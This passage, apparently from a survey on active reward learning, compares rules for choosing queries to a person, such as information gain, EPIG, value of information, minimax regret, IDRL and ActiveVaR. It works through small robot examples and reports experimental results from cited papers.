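The factor xᵀΛ⁻¹x is the variance of the learner's estimate of the difference in reward between the two options, and p(1 − p) is largest when the learner thinks the person is about equally likely to choose either one. Suppose β = 1 and the learner has nine units of information about the mud weight and one about the time weight. If the learner predicts both answers are equally likely, comparing options that differ by one muddy square gains 0.020 bits, while comparing options that differ by one move gains 0.161 bits. If the learner were 95%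 sure which option the person would choose, the comparison about time would gain only 0.033 bits.

*Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) lists a rival rule that ranks comparisons only by how uncertain the learner is about the difference in reward between the two options. This rule can select a pair whose winner is obvious if the learner is still unsure how large the difference is.

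For demonstrations, Villin and colleagues obtain M from the curvature of the best achievable value as the weights change. The curvature is zero along any direction that the environment can't reveal, such as potential shaping, so those directions add nothing to the score. They tried several ways of reducing the matrix to a single number, and the log-determinant worked best. M depends on the true weights, which the learner doesn't know, so it must use its current estimate. Their guarantee holds only after the learner has cycled through the available environments often enough for that estimate to be reliable.

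### What greedy selection guarantees

A greedy learner picks the query with the highest immediate gain and ignores how the answer might combine with later ones. Planning the whole sequence of queries is rarely practical. Golovin, Krause and Ray (2010) note in *Near-Optimal Bayesian Active Learning with Noisy Observations* that finding the best plan, or even one close to it, is NP-hard.

Greedy selection has guarantees in simple settings. When a learner picks a batch of queries in advance and their information matrices are fixed, each query adds less to the log-determinant the more queries the batch already contains. *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses this property to show that a greedy batch reaches at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the best possible log-determinant. When the learner adapts to each answer and the answers contain no errors, greedy selection needs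 at most ln(1/p_min) + 1 times the minimum expected number of questions, where p_min is the prior probability of the least likely candidate. With 16 equally likely candidates, this factor is about 3.8.

Random errors weaken these results. In *Sequential Information Maximization*, Chen, Hassani and colleagues (2015) prove a guarantee that depends on how well the answers can be told apart despite the noise. If the answers are too hard to distinguish, the greedy learner fails to select informative tests. In *Learning Multimodal Rewards from Rankings*, Myers, Bıyık and colleagues (2021) show that greedy information gain can miss the optimum by more than any constant factor. They use it anyway because it works well in practice, whereas volume removal, which has a stronger guarantee, tends to select questions with noisy answers.

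Greedy selection can also fail when two answers are useful only together. Suppose a robot serves two owners and needs to know whether they agree about mud. It starts with a 50% probability that each owner dislikes mud, independently of the other. One owner's answer leaves the probability of agreement at 50%, so neither question alone has any information gain about agreement, although asking both would settle it. Golovin and colleagues construct cases with n candidates where a greedy learner seeking information about a group of candidates needs on the order of n/log n times as many questions as the best plan. They prove the same for a learner that greedily maximizes value of information.

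Their alternative scores each question by the pairs of candidates from different groups that it would separate, with each pair weighted by its probability. This requires at most 2 ln(1/p_min) + 1 times as many questions as the best plan. In simulated experiments to distinguish economic theories, a fast approximation of the method usually beat information gain, but information gain did slightly better when the theories' parameters could vary more widely.

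### Information about what?

The robot with two owners would have had no trouble if it had sought information about both owners' rewards, since each question is worth 1 bit by that measure. But seeking information about everything can also waste questions. In another example from Golovin and colleagues, n candidates are equally likely, each test confirms or rules out one of them, and the learner only needs to know whether a particular candidate is the true one. Testing that candidate would be enough, but all the tests are equally informative about which candidate is true, so a learner that seeks the full answer may need n/2 tests on average.

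The main objection to information gain is therefore that the formula doesn't say what the information should be about. Suppose the robot with the unknown mud penalty will only ever face detours that cost 14.5, and wants to predict what its reliable owner would do there:

| Detour cost when watching the owner | Bits about the penalty | Bits about the owner's choice at 14.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.81 | 0.04 |
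| 8 | 1.00 | 0.10 |
| 12 | 0.81 | 0.21 |
| 14.5 | 0.45 | 0.45 |

The best question about the penalty is at c = 8, but the best question for predicting the owner's choice is at c = 14.5.

Bickford Smith and colleagues make this change of target into a general rule, expected predictive information gain (EPIG). The learner draws a target situation x\* from the distribution it expects to face, and averages the mutual information between the answer to its query and the unknown answer y\* in that situation:

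EPIG(q) = average over x\* of I(y; y\* | q, x\*)

This score is zero exactly when no possible answer would change the target predictions, as *When, Where, How* (2026) notes when it applies the score to tables of data.

Information about a model's parameters can grow without limit while predictions stay as uncertain as before. In an example from Bickford Smith and colleagues, the learner estimates an unknown curve but needs to predict only its values between 0 and 1. It measures the curve at the points M, 2M and so on up to M². As M grows, the information gained about the curve as a whole grows without limit, but the information about the values between 0 and 1 falls to zero because the measurements are too far away.

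Their classification experiments showed the same problem. In one, the learner had to tell handwritten 1s from 7s but could request labels for images of any digit, and EPIG did much better than maximizing information about the parameters. In another, with 100,000 unlabelled examples to choose from, maximizing parameter information did worse than choosing at random because the learner kept selecting extreme cases. *Test Distribution-Aware Active Learning* (2021) had presented an earlier version of EPIG as protection against distribution shift, but the failure doesn't require a shift, because a larger pool from the same source contains more extreme cases.

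These experiments did not involve learning rewards, and Bickford Smith and colleagues point out that parameters and predictions are closely tied in linear models. But the choice of target still matters for a linear reward if some features never come up in use. A robot that will never encounter lava does not benefit from a precise lava weight, yet learning that weight still increases the gain measured by the log-determinant. Rescaling the lava feature doesn't fix this, because the scaling cancels out of the gain. The learner could instead seek information about returns, the total rewards of the policies it might follow. Lava would then have no effect on the score, since no available route crosses it.

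Learning to predict the person's choices may still not help the robot choose well. In the repaired version of the two-state example, observing one action in B gives 0.010 bits of information about the person's next action there, while observing one in A gives 0.008 bits about the next action in A. EPIG would favor B if the robot expected to face both states equally often, because knowing how often the person makes mistakes in B helps predict their actions. Bajgar and colleagues propose measuring information about whether the robot's planned action is correct, nearly correct or wrong. Asking about B then has no information gain, because the robot already knows that its action there is the best one. But entropy depends only on probabilities, so the score doesn't reflect how much reward the robot stands to lose within each category.

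## Decision relevance: asking what could change the agent's choice

A question's value of information is how much the robot's expected reward would increase if it had the answer before acting. Ronald Howard introduced the idea in 1966 to work out what a decision-maker should pay for a fact before choosing. It is measured in units of reward, whereas information gain is measured in bits.

### Value of information

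For a query q with possible answers y,

VOI(q) = Σ P(y | q) max_π V(π | y, q) − max_π V(π)

Here V(π) is the expected total reward of policy π in deployment, averaged over the learner's posterior. V(π | y, q) is the same average after the learner updates on the answer y. The first term describes a robot that hears the answer before choosing its policy, and the second describes a robot that chooses without asking.

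Suppose the robot knows only that the mud penalty m lies between 0 and 16, and every detour it will face has a penalty of c = 14.5. The expected mud penalty is 8, so it plans to cross. It can first watch its reliable owner choose between the mud and a detour with c = 8. If the owner crosses, the expected mud penalty falls to 4, and if the owner goes round, it rises to 12. Both are below 14.5, so the robot crosses either way, and the question has no value even though it yields 1 bit, the most that any question can.

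At c = 14.5, the owner goes round with probability 9.4%. If the owner does, the penalty must be between 14.5 and 16, with an average of 15.25, so the robot goes round too and saves 0.75 on average. The question is worth 0.094 × 0.75, or about 0.07.

| Detour cost when watching the owner | Bits about the penalty | Value for a robot that will face 14.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 12 | 0.81 | 0 |
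| 14 | 0.54 | 0.063 |
| 14.5 | 0.45 | 0.070 |
| 15 | 0.34 | 0.063 |

The question at c = 12 gives 0.21 bits about what the owner would do at 14.5, but it has no value on its own because neither answer would change the agent's choice. Even if the owner goes round, the expected penalty is only 14, which is still below 14.5.

Value of information is also the expected drop in D, the expected regret of the best compromise policy, so no question can be worth more than D, which is 0.07 here. The question at c = 14.5 reaches this limit, which makes it worth as much as knowing the penalty exactly. A learner that instead halved the penalty's range three times would gain 3 bits of information about the penalty, but they would be worth only 0.063 to the robot.

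If the burden of interrupting the owner is greater than 0.07, the robot should cross without asking. *Proactive Service Agents* (2026) subtracts the burden of a question from its value, and notes that the value can be positive only if the answer changes the agent's beliefs, what it has permission to do, or the value of its later actions. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) applies a penalty for the user's effort in answering as well as for the question. It compares asking with acting, and adds some value to acting because the user may respond with a correction.

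### The argument for decision relevance

The case for ranking questions by their value of information rests on four premises:

1. People want a learned reward function for the sake of what an agent will do with it.
2. The reward function affects what the agent does only through the policy it leads the agent to choose.
3. If the agent would choose the same policy after every possible answer, asking the question does not change what the agent does.
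4. A person can answer only a limited number of questions.

A learner that asks questions to improve its policy should skip those that cannot change the policy and ask the one it expects to improve it most. *On Open-Ended Information Seeking for Information Elicitation Agents* (De Lima and Yang, 2026) gives the example of a recruiter who could ask whether a candidate would relocate or prefers coffee to tea. Each answer may provide one bit of information, but only the first is likely to matter to the recruiter.

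The same reasoning shows which state to query in the two-state example from the discussion of policy entropy. If the robot will act once in each state, observing one action in A is worth 0.069, while observing one in B is worth nothing, even with the repaired numbers.

The first premise is false for some users, such as researchers who study animal behavior or human preferences and want the reward function for its own sake. Bajgar and colleagues recommend information gain for these researchers.

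*Active Reward Learning for Co-Robotic Vision Based Exploration in Bandwidth Limited Environments* (Jamieson, How and Girdhar, 2020) supports the argument with an experiment on a simulated underwater robot in the middle of a task. The robot looked for scenes that interest a scientist. It could send back only a few of its images, and the scientist labeled each one as interesting or not. For each unsent image, the robot calculated how much better its best path would be than its current path under each possible label. It sent the image with the largest expected improvement, which amounts to choosing by value of information.

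In 69,120 simulated missions, on artificial maps and a map of a real coral reef, this rule matched or beat every other rule for choosing images. It collected up to 17% more reward per mission than the next-best rule. Choosing images by information gain produced a more accurate map of the scientist's interests, but the robot collected less reward. The choice of rule mattered less when the robot could send nearly every image, or when labels came back so slowly that it learned almost nothing before the mission ended.

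Information gain can also do badly when the reward has many unknown parts. In *Simultaneous Forward and Inverse Human-in-the-Loop Optimization* (2026), a simulated learner needed 958 random queries to reduce its error in predicting preferences to 10%. It needed 563 with information gain and 413 with boundary lookahead, a rule whose questions seem to concentrate near the point where the person's preference flips. As the number of dimensions grew, information gain lost its advantage and eventually needed more queries than random questioning. However, these figures only measure preference prediction, and good predictions do not always lead to good decisions.

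### Questions that are valuable only together

The third premise is true of the last question a learner asks, but an earlier answer can make a later question valuable. For example, an optional route might have a reward of w₁ + w₂ − 1.5, where w₁ depends on whether the owner likes gravel and w₂ on whether the owner likes shade. Each weight is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and staying at home has a reward of 0.

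The route has an expected payoff of −1.5, so the robot stays at home. Learning that the owner likes gravel raises this to −0.5, and the robot still stays at home. Either question alone is therefore worth nothing. But there is a 25% chance that the owner likes both, which would raise the payoff to 0.5, so asking both questions is worth 0.125. Each question has an information gain of 1 bit, so a learner using information gain would ask both.

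A better plan is to ask about gravel first, and about shade only if the owner likes gravel. This takes 1.5 questions on average, so it is worthwhile if the penalty per question is less than about 0.083. A learner that looks only one question ahead would not ask either question.

An unreliable owner creates the same problem on the muddy board. For a Boltzmann-rational owner with β = 2, the question at c = 14.5 is still worth about 0.05. With β = 0.5, no single question about a detour has any value. The owner might go round by mistake, so no single answer can raise the expected penalty above about 14. But if the owner went round twice at c = 16, the expected penalty would be 14.7, and the robot would go round too.

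A learner can detect this situation by calculating D, which is 0.125 for the gravel route and 0.07 for the mud, even though each question on its own scores zero. When every question scores zero, the learner should therefore stop only if D is also close to zero. Otherwise it can score pairs of questions, or choose questions by information gain until one becomes valuable.

Cohn, Durfee and Singh, in *Comparing Action-Query Strategies in Semi-Autonomous Agents* (2011), measured how much this short-sightedness matters. They asked a simulated operator what action to take in a chosen state, and scored each question by its expected myopic gain, which they had introduced a year earlier, with Maxim, in *Selecting Operator Queries using Expected Myopic Gain*. If π_old is the best policy before the answer and π_new is the best one afterwards, then

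Gain(q, y) = V(π_new | y, q) − V(π_old | y, q)

The gain from an answer is the expected value of the policy the agent would choose after hearing it, minus that of the policy it would have chosen before, with both values calculated under the updated beliefs. The average of this gain over the possible answers is the value of information. A rule for choosing questions based on this gain was compared with the policy-entropy rule of Lopes and colleagues.

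The test was a 21-by-21 grid with two hidden regions, each of which could be a goal or a puddle, and 2,500 candidate reward functions. The discount factor changed the results:

| Discount factor | Result over five questions |
|---|---|
| 0.2 | Expected gain did much better throughout; policy entropy did about as well as random questions |
| 0.9 | Expected gain did better on questions 2 to 4 |
| 0.99 | Expected gain was ahead at first; policy entropy did better on questions 4 and 5 |
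| 0.999 | Expected gain did better again |

With a discount factor of 0.2, only the squares near the start matter, and policy entropy does not account for where the agent will go. At 0.999, the agent spends so long near the goal that the penalty for brushing past a puddle becomes negligible, so the expected-gain rule mostly selects questions about the region around the goal. At intermediate discount factors, both regions matter. Each question selected by expected gain was the best available if no more were to follow, but policy entropy happened to select a better combination.

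### The cost of planning

To calculate the value of a question, the learner has to work out what it would do after each possible answer. Cohn and colleagues limit this to one planning problem per answer by planning for the average reward, as Ramachandran and Amir's result allows. On the 21-by-21 grid, the learner still has to solve up to 1,764 planning problems (one for each of four actions in 441 states) before it can choose a question.

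The second test was a simulated highway with infinitely many states, where the learner drew possible questions at random and scored as many as it had time for. Scoring a question by policy entropy was about 200 times faster than scoring it by expected gain. With less than about three seconds to choose, the learner found better questions using policy entropy because it could score more of them. With more time, it did better using expected gain, while the questions it found using policy entropy stopped improving.

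A hybrid of the two methods did at least as well as either, however much time it had. It first ranked 16 random questions by policy entropy, then calculated the expected gain of the highest-ranked ones until time ran out. When the learner asked several questions in a row, ranking them first as a filter increased the computation by only about 4%. The filter works because a question is unlikely to change the policy if the learner can already predict the answer, though an unpredictable answer may not change it either.

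Faster computers have reduced the delay since 2011, but planning for a complicated robot can still take hours. Later methods save computation by considering only a few candidate policies or by replacing the value of a policy with something easier to calculate.

### When the deployment task is unknown

A learner can't calculate a question's value without knowing where the robot will act. Suppose the designers expect detours of 14.5, but the robot ends up facing detours of c = 6. Without further information it would go round, since the expected mud penalty is 8. If the learner had asked at c = 8, the owner would have crossed half the time, and in those cases the robot could cross at an expected penalty of 4 instead of taking the detour of 6. That question would have been worth 1. Asking at 14.5 would have been worth nothing, because even after the owner crosses there, the expected penalty is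 7.25, so the robot would still go round. Even on the expected task, that question would have gained at most 0.07.

The learner can reduce this risk by averaging each question's value over the tasks it might face. If every detour from 0 to 16 is equally likely, the question at c = 8 has an average value of 0.5, compared with 0.17 for the question at c = 14.5, so the most informative question is also the most valuable. On this board, the two rules select different questions only when the designers have some information about where the robot will go, and that information needs to be right.

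De Lima and Yang raise the more basic objection that some conversations have no specified decision to improve. A recruiter who unexpectedly learns that a candidate worked at NASA may want to ask about the mission without knowing what decision the answer would affect. A recruiter restricted to questions about known decisions would work through a checklist and miss such discoveries.

A learner can also choose questions without referring to a task. Demonstrations convey some features better than others, so Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Asking Smarter Questions*, direct comparisons at the features left unclear. They also tell the person which features to attend to. When questions were few, their targeted prior beat standard active preference learning by up to 30.8% in simulation. In a user study, the targeting and the explanations each improved reward recovery. Because the method targets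 whatever the demonstrations left unclear, it may ask about a feature that never affects the robot's choices.

### Minimax regret

Several methods avoid some of these difficulties while still concentrating on what the agent will do. Bajgar and colleagues' measure of information about whether a planned action is correct belongs to this group, as does Brown and colleagues' estimate of near-worst-case loss. An earlier method needs no probabilities over rewards. Regan and Boutilier (2009), in *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes*, start only with a set of feasible reward functions, for example an upper and lower bound on every reward. They define two quantities:

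MR(π) = max over feasible r of Regret(π, r)

MMR = min over π of MR(π)

Maximum regret (MR) is the most that a policy could lose. The minimax-regret policy minimizes it, as the cautious choice does in the mud problem at c = 6. For a detour of 14.5, crossing the mud could lose at most 1.5, while going round could lose 14.5. Crossing with a probability of about 91% reduces the largest expected loss to 1.36. If a learner can reduce its policy's maximum regret to zero, it has proved that the policy is optimal without assuming that any reward function is more likely than another.

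Each question asks whether the reward for a given action in a given state is at least b, where b is the midpoint of the current bounds on that reward. Either answer halves the gap between the bounds. People find it hard to put numbers on their preferences, so the learner can instead ask them to choose between a guaranteed outcome and a gamble.

One way to choose the next question is to halve the largest gap, which reduces uncertainty about the reward without considering the policy. Regan and Boutilier's alternative, the current-solution rule, uses the minimax-regret policy and the policy that would beat it by the most under some feasible reward function. It multiplies the gap for each state and action by how often either policy takes that action in that state, then picks the highest result. If neither policy goes near the lava, the lava question scores zero, even if its gap is wide.

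They tested both rules on 20 random problems with 10 states and five actions, or 50 unknown rewards each:

- The current-solution rule brought the maximum regret to zero after fewer than 100 questions on average, and found a nearly optimal policy after fewer than 50.
- At the end, the remaining gaps still added up to 67.8% of their original total.
- Halving the largest gap reduced the total to 15.6%, but regret fell more slowly.

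In a larger problem, a program had to divide computing resources between two servers as demand changed. Maximum regret fell to almost zero after 200 questions, which covered about 12% of the 900 combinations of state and action. A method that planned for the lowest possible reward, instead of the largest possible regret, asked questions about 68% of the combinations.

Finding the minimax-regret policy is slow. The program starts with a short list of reward functions and finds the best policy against them. It then searches for a feasible reward function under which that policy has greater regret, adds it to the list, and repeats until it finds none. The search has a yes-or-no variable for every action in every state, so exact solutions were practical only for small problems. An approximation that lets these variables take values between 0 and 1 was much faster and had an average error well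 below 10%. In *Robust Online Optimization of Reward-uncertain MDPs* (2011), Regan and Boutilier also reduced the computation by keeping a set of policies that might still be best, and adding to it or pruning it as answers came in.

The method treats every answer as correct. A mistaken answer can remove the true reward function from the feasible set, and the learner may then report zero regret for a bad policy. Regan and Boutilier left noisy answers to future work.

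### Information about differences between policies

*Information Directed Reward Learning for Reinforcement Learning* (Lindner, Turchetta and colleagues, 2021) chooses questions by how much information they give about which policy is best, rather than about the whole reward function. In the paper's example, a robot has four moves to collect food for someone whose tastes it doesn't know. It can ask about an apple, corn, a cherry and a pear. The two routes that might be best both pass the cherry, and neither reaches the pear, so the choice between them depends only on whether the person prefers the apple or the corn. The robot needs to ask only about those two, while a learner trying to learn the whole reward function would ask about all four.

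Their method, IDRL, chooses a question in three steps:

1. Draw several reward functions from the posterior and find a good policy for each. These are the candidate policies.
2. Pick the two candidates whose difference in total reward is most uncertain.
3. Ask the question with the highest information gain about that difference.

If G(π) is the total reward of a policy, the last step maximizes I(G(π₁) − G(π₂); y). When the learner's beliefs about rewards are normally distributed, this means choosing the question that leaves the smallest variance in the difference. With a variance of 1 for each food, the difference in reward between the two routes has a variance of 2. An exact answer about the apple reduces that variance to 1, a gain of 0.5 bits, while an answer about the cherry leaves it at 2 and gains nothing.

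Lindner and colleagues considered asking questions to find out which policy is best, but a learner cannot track probabilities over all possible policies. The learner would also waste questions on choosing between policies that earn nearly the same reward.

IDRL values questions that make partial progress. On the gravel route, a question about w₁ reduces the entropy of the difference between going and staying from 1.5 bits to 1 bit, so the learner asks it even though the answer alone cannot change its choice. But the score measures uncertainty about the difference, not whether an answer could change the difference's sign. In the mud example, the difference between crossing and going round is 14.5 − m, and information about it is the same as information about m, so IDRL would start with the worthless question at c = 8. If the owner crosses there, though, going round is no longer a candidate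 and the learner can stop.

Experiments with simulated experts found large benefits in some tasks. In two of them, a simulated robot had to move along a corridor and stop at a goal. After 20 questions, the regret of the resulting policy was:

| Method | Swimming robot | Four-legged robot |
|---|---|---|
| Random questions | 11.8 | 15 |
| Information gain about the reward | 13.3 | 17.2 |
| IDRL, candidates updated 20 times | 2.4 | 2.2 |
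| IDRL, candidates updated 4 times | 2.8 | 5 |
| IDRL, candidates updated once | 7.6 | 12 |

IDRL began with clips of the robot near its starting point and moved farther along the corridor as the policy improved, while the other methods spread their questions along the whole corridor. IDRL's reward function was not necessarily more accurate overall. The full version of IDRL took about 40 hours, compared with two or three for the alternatives. Updating the candidates only once reduced this to about 20 hours for the swimmer and 10 for the four-legged robot.

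In a simple driving task, IDRL was only slightly better than information gain. A version with a neural network learned eight standard movement tasks from 1,400 comparisons. It was faster on average, but worse than random questioning in a few tasks. Lindner and colleagues warn that IDRL aims for a good policy in one environment, so it may not be the best way to learn a reward function that generalizes. They suggest that future versions look for good policies across a distribution of environments.

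### Learning the reward up to equivalent behavior

Ellis and colleagues let the designer choose an alignment function f(r, r′), which is high when two reward functions agree in the way that matters for deployment. The learned reward function should agree with the true one, but the true one is unknown, so the learner draws two reward functions from its posterior and treats one as the truth. It asks the question whose answer is expected to make two draws from the updated posterior agree the most.

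After an answer y, the probability of drawing r and r′ is proportional to P(y | r, q) P(y | r′, q) times their current probabilities. Averaging over the possible answers gives the score

Score(q) = Σ_y E[P(y | r, q) P(y | r′, q) f(r, r′)] / E[P(y | r″, q)]

The sum is over answers, and each E is an average over reward functions drawn independently from the current posterior. The learner can therefore use one set of samples to score every possible question, without drawing new samples for each answer. If f is easy to calculate, the learner does not have to plan either. An earlier rule by Wilde, Kulić and Smith compares the best trajectories for two plausible rewards, so the learner has to find those trajectories first.

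They use three versions of f:

- Log-likelihood takes a set of comparisons and asks how probable the choices favored by one reward function would be for a person with the other. It adds the logarithms of these probabilities, in both directions.
- EPIC, a distance between reward functions that Gleave and colleagues introduced, removes the effects of potential shaping and scale before comparing them. The alignment is the negative of this distance.
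- The ρ-projection takes a fixed set of trajectories and calculates the probability that a Boltzmann-rational person would choose each one. The alignment is the negative of the distance between the two lists of probabilities.

The first and third versions use comparisons or trajectories from the deployment environment.

Information gain is a special case. Let f be log P(r | answers), the logarithm of the posterior probability of r after the new answer. This f does not depend on r′, so the average over r′ cancels the denominator, and the score becomes the expected logarithm of the posterior probability, which is the negative of the expected remaining entropy. The entropy before the question is the same for every question, so maximizing this score also maximizes information gain. The equivalence is only formal, since this f does not compare two reward functions.

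A simpler f shows how the method can behave on the earlier examples. Let f be 0 if two reward functions lead to the same choice in deployment and −1 if they don't. The score then measures how often two reward functions drawn from the posterior lead to different choices. Before any question is asked, the choices at c = 14.5 differ 17% of the time. Asking at c = 8 reduces this to 15%, while asking at c = 14.5 reduces it to zero.

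| Measure of a question | Watching at c = 8 | Watching at c = 14.5 | Asking about gravel only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information gain about the reward (bits) | 1.00 | 0.45 | 1.00 |
| Value of information | 0 | 0.07 | 0 |
| Guaranteed fall in minimax regret | 0.14 | 1.36 | 0.06 |
| Information about the difference between policies, as in IDRL (bits) | 1.00 | 0.45 | 0.50 |
| Fall in disagreement, with the simple f above | 0.02 | 0.17 | 0.13 |

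Only the first two figures in each row are comparable, because the columns use different tasks and the rows use different units. The fall in disagreement selects the right detour question and gives credit for the first step on the gravel route. But it weights every disagreement equally, however little reward depends on it. A designer could use the regret between the two reward functions as f, but would have to solve the planning problems again.

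In 2024, Ellis and colleagues tested their method on three tasks where the robot or program would be used in a different setting from the one in which the questions were asked. They simulated the people and set β so that about 95% of answers were correct. In the first task, 15 random features determined the reward. For deployment, they changed the distribution of 10 features so that the values clustered around −1 and +1 but the average and spread stayed almost the same. Over 50 random sets of weights, the log-likelihood and ρ-projection rules did significantly better than information gain on both measures.

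The second task was to learn where a robot arm should hold a spoon for a patient. There were 20 possible target positions, and the questions used a Sawyer arm while deployment used a Jaco arm. All three alignment rules beat information gain on all three measures. In the third task, the learner compared comments on r/askvet, a Reddit forum about animal health, and used the learned reward to judge comments on r/askphilosophy. The reward was a weighted sum of features such as readability, sentiment and relevance. Log-likelihood and the ρ-projection again did better than information gain, although log-likelihood unexpectedly did best even when the measure was the ρ-projection. Ellis and colleagues suggest this may be because the learner looks only one question ahead.

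The largest improvement over information gain in these tests was 85%. However, the tests measured the same kinds of alignment that the rules were designed to increase, and the results did not include how much reward an agent would lose by acting on what it had learned. The results show that a learner can use questions in one setting to make better predictions in another if it has representative examples from the second.

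## Choosing the states in which to ask for a demonstration

To request a demonstration, a learner picks a state and asks the person to act from there. Most methods ask for a single action. Bajgar and colleagues also ask for whole trajectories, because people may find it more natural, for example, to drive for a while in a simulator than to label many unrelated snapshots. The best state to ask about can depend on whether the person will give a single action or a trajectory.

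### States where the candidate rewards disagree

The policy-entropy rule of Lopes, Melo and Montesano works as follows:

1. Draw a sample of reward functions from the posterior.
2. For each one, calculate how often a Boltzmann-rational person would take each action in each state.
3. Compute the binned entropy of these probabilities for each action in a state, and average it over the actions.
4. Ask for an action in the state with the highest average, update the posterior and repeat.

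Posterior sampling has already produced the Q-values, so computing the scores takes little extra time. But a score in bits doesn't measure how well the robot would perform, so the learner has no meaningful stopping point.

Melo and Lopes (2013), in *Multi-class Generalized Binary Search for Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, start with a finite list of candidate reward functions and work out the best action in every state under each one. The candidates then vote on each state, with weights equal to their probabilities. The score of a state is

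W(s) = max over a of Σ P(h) h(s, a)

The sum runs over the candidates h, and h(s, a) is 1 if the candidate recommends action a in state s and −1 if it doesn't. W is 1 when the vote is unanimous and falls as support for the leading action weakens. The learner asks about the state with the lowest W.

On the mud problem, this is a binary search. Suppose the penalty is equally likely to be any of the 16 values 0.5, 1.5, ..., 15.5. At a detour of c = 8, crossing is the better choice for half the values, so W is 0. At c = 14, it is the better choice for 14 of the 16, so W is 0.75. The learner therefore asks at c = 8 first and keeps halving the list. If the owner answers reliably, the learner identifies the penalty in four questions.

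If the owner makes mistakes, the learner can't rule candidates out completely. Instead, it multiplies the probability of every candidate under which the owner's choice was best by one number, and the probability of the rest by a smaller number. Eventually a single candidate, such as 7.5, may hold most of the probability, so at every detour one choice is much more likely than the other to be best. In that case the learner asks at c = 7 or c = 8, because the leading candidate is the only one whose best choice changes between those two detours.

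Melo and Lopes prove that, with H candidates, the probability of having the wrong favorite after t questions is at most

H (1 − λ)^t

The learner is therefore right with probability at least 1 − δ after (1/λ) ln(H/δ) questions. The number λ depends on how often the expert makes mistakes, how often the learner assumes they do, and how evenly the available questions can split the candidates.

Suppose the owner picks the worse route 10% of the time. The bound is tightest if the learner assumes an error rate of 25%, which makes λ equal to 0.1. The learner then needs at most 58 questions to identify one of the 16 penalties with 95% confidence, and a list of 500 candidates would raise this limit only to 92. But if the learner assumes the correct rate of 10%, λ is zero and the bound guarantees nothing. Melo and Lopes gave their learner the correct rate in their experiments, so the bound doesn't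 apply to those results.

The bound also requires that every state have a single best action under each candidate, and that any two states be linked by a chain of states along which only one candidate's best action changes at each step. The detours meet this second condition, but an unrestricted set of reward functions does not. With |A| actions and |S| states there are |A|^|S| possible policies, and each is the best policy for some reward function. If the learner considers all of them, an answer in one state tells it nothing about any other, so it has to ask in every state and gains almost nothing by choosing its questions carefully. Active learning helps here because the designer has restricted the rewards in advance, for example to weighted sums of a few features.

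The experiments support this. With 500 candidate reward functions and an expert who erred 10% of the time, the learner needed only about 10 questions in a driving task with 16,875 states. It needed about 20 in a maze of 900 states, possibly because the only reward was at the goal and many candidates led to similar policies across large parts of the maze. It did better on both tasks than on random problems of 50 or 100 states, which had no structure to exploit. On random problems with 10 states, the method matched or slightly beat the expected-gain rule of Cohn and colleagues and used far less computation. The candidates always included the true reward function, so these tests don't show what happens when the learner's assumptions are wrong.

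### Critiques of the robot's own trajectories

A person may struggle to name the best action in a state shown out of context, or may not understand what the robot can do. In *Active Reward Learning from Critiques* (2018), Cui and Niekum have the robot propose a trajectory instead. The person cuts it into segments and labels each one good or bad. Workers at a remote call center could do this for a robot in trouble, without going to it to demonstrate.

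The learner assigns a good label the probability P(a | s, r), which is the Boltzmann probability of the action, and a bad label the probability 1 − P(a | s, r). This model is crude when two actions are equally good, because it gives each a 50% chance of a bad label even though the person is told to label every optimal action good.

To choose a trajectory, their method, ARC, goes through these steps:

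1. Sample reward functions from the posterior and generate a trajectory from the best policy for each. A trajectory that follows one consistent reward function is easier for a person to judge than one assembled from individually informative moves.
2. For each move, estimate how far a good label and a bad label would each shift the posterior, and weight the two shifts by the probabilities of the labels.
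3. Add up the results along the trajectory, multiplying the weight by 0.9 at each move, because the estimates for later moves rely on guesses about the earlier labels.
4. Show the person the trajectory with the highest total.

The total approximates information gain about the reward, so it takes no account of the robot's policy.

Cui and Niekum compared ARC with the method of Lopes and colleagues on 100 random 8-by-8 gridworlds. A person would have needed about two cuts to label an eight-move trajectory for ARC, while the other method received eight separate demonstrations in each round. Per round, the demonstrations reduced the robot's loss faster at first, but ARC had nearly caught up after 12 rounds. If one cut counts as the same effort as one demonstration, ARC did better per unit of effort. In a small task where a robot learned to place an object near two others, ARC had the lowest loss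 from the fifth round onward, even without adjusting for effort.

All these tests used the optimal policy in place of a person, so they don't measure how long people take to cut up a trajectory or how consistently they do it. ARC is also slow, because it has to sample the posterior twice more for every candidate move, and each sample requires solving a planning problem.

### States where the robot could lose most

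Brown and colleagues designed ActiveVaR to ask where the robot's current policy might perform badly. Let Loss(s, r) be the regret of that policy if it starts in state s and the true reward function is r. The learner doesn't know r, so it has a distribution of losses. Value at risk, a measure from finance, is a high quantile of that distribution:

VaR_α(s) = the smallest z for which P(Loss(s, r) ≤ z) ≥ α

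With α at 0.95, the learner gives the loss at most a 5% chance of exceeding this value. On the six-square board, after the owner has moved down once, the robot plans to take the dry route and has a 14% chance of losing 3.42 by doing so, so the value at risk at the start is 3.42. After a second move down, the chance is 3%, and the value at risk drops to zero.

The value at risk would also drop to zero if the 3% chance were of losing 3,000, because it ignores the size of any loss beyond its quantile. A designer who worries about rare disasters therefore has to set α very high, and the learner then needs many posterior samples to estimate the value at risk.

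The algorithm is short:

1. Sample reward functions from the posterior.
2. Find the most probable reward function and the best policy for it.
3. For each state, calculate that policy's loss under every sampled reward function, sort the losses and read off the value at risk.
4. Ask for an action in the state with the highest value, and update the posterior.
5. Repeat until the highest value is below a threshold.

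The threshold has a practical meaning, unlike a threshold in bits. Brown and colleagues suggest dividing the loss by the return of the best policy, so that a user can ask for a policy whose return is within 5% of the best possible. The division works only if the best return is positive.

One of their gridworlds shows how ActiveVaR differs from policy entropy. The learner has to infer what each color of cell is worth. After one demonstration, both rules select the same state in the bottom right corner. Policy entropy then selects another state beside a blue cell. ActiveVaR instead selects a state beside a yellow cell, because a robot starting on the right has to cross blue whatever blue is worth, so knowing its value wouldn't improve the route.

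On random 8-by-8 boards with 48 features, ActiveVaR reduced the robot's loss faster than choosing states by policy entropy or at random. Its advantage was larger when informative states were rarer. When nearly every state revealed something about the reward, choosing a starting state at random for a critique worked almost as well. On a board with a barrier and few informative states, choosing states at random took 3.45 times as many demonstrations as ActiveVaR to bring the worst loss below 0.01.

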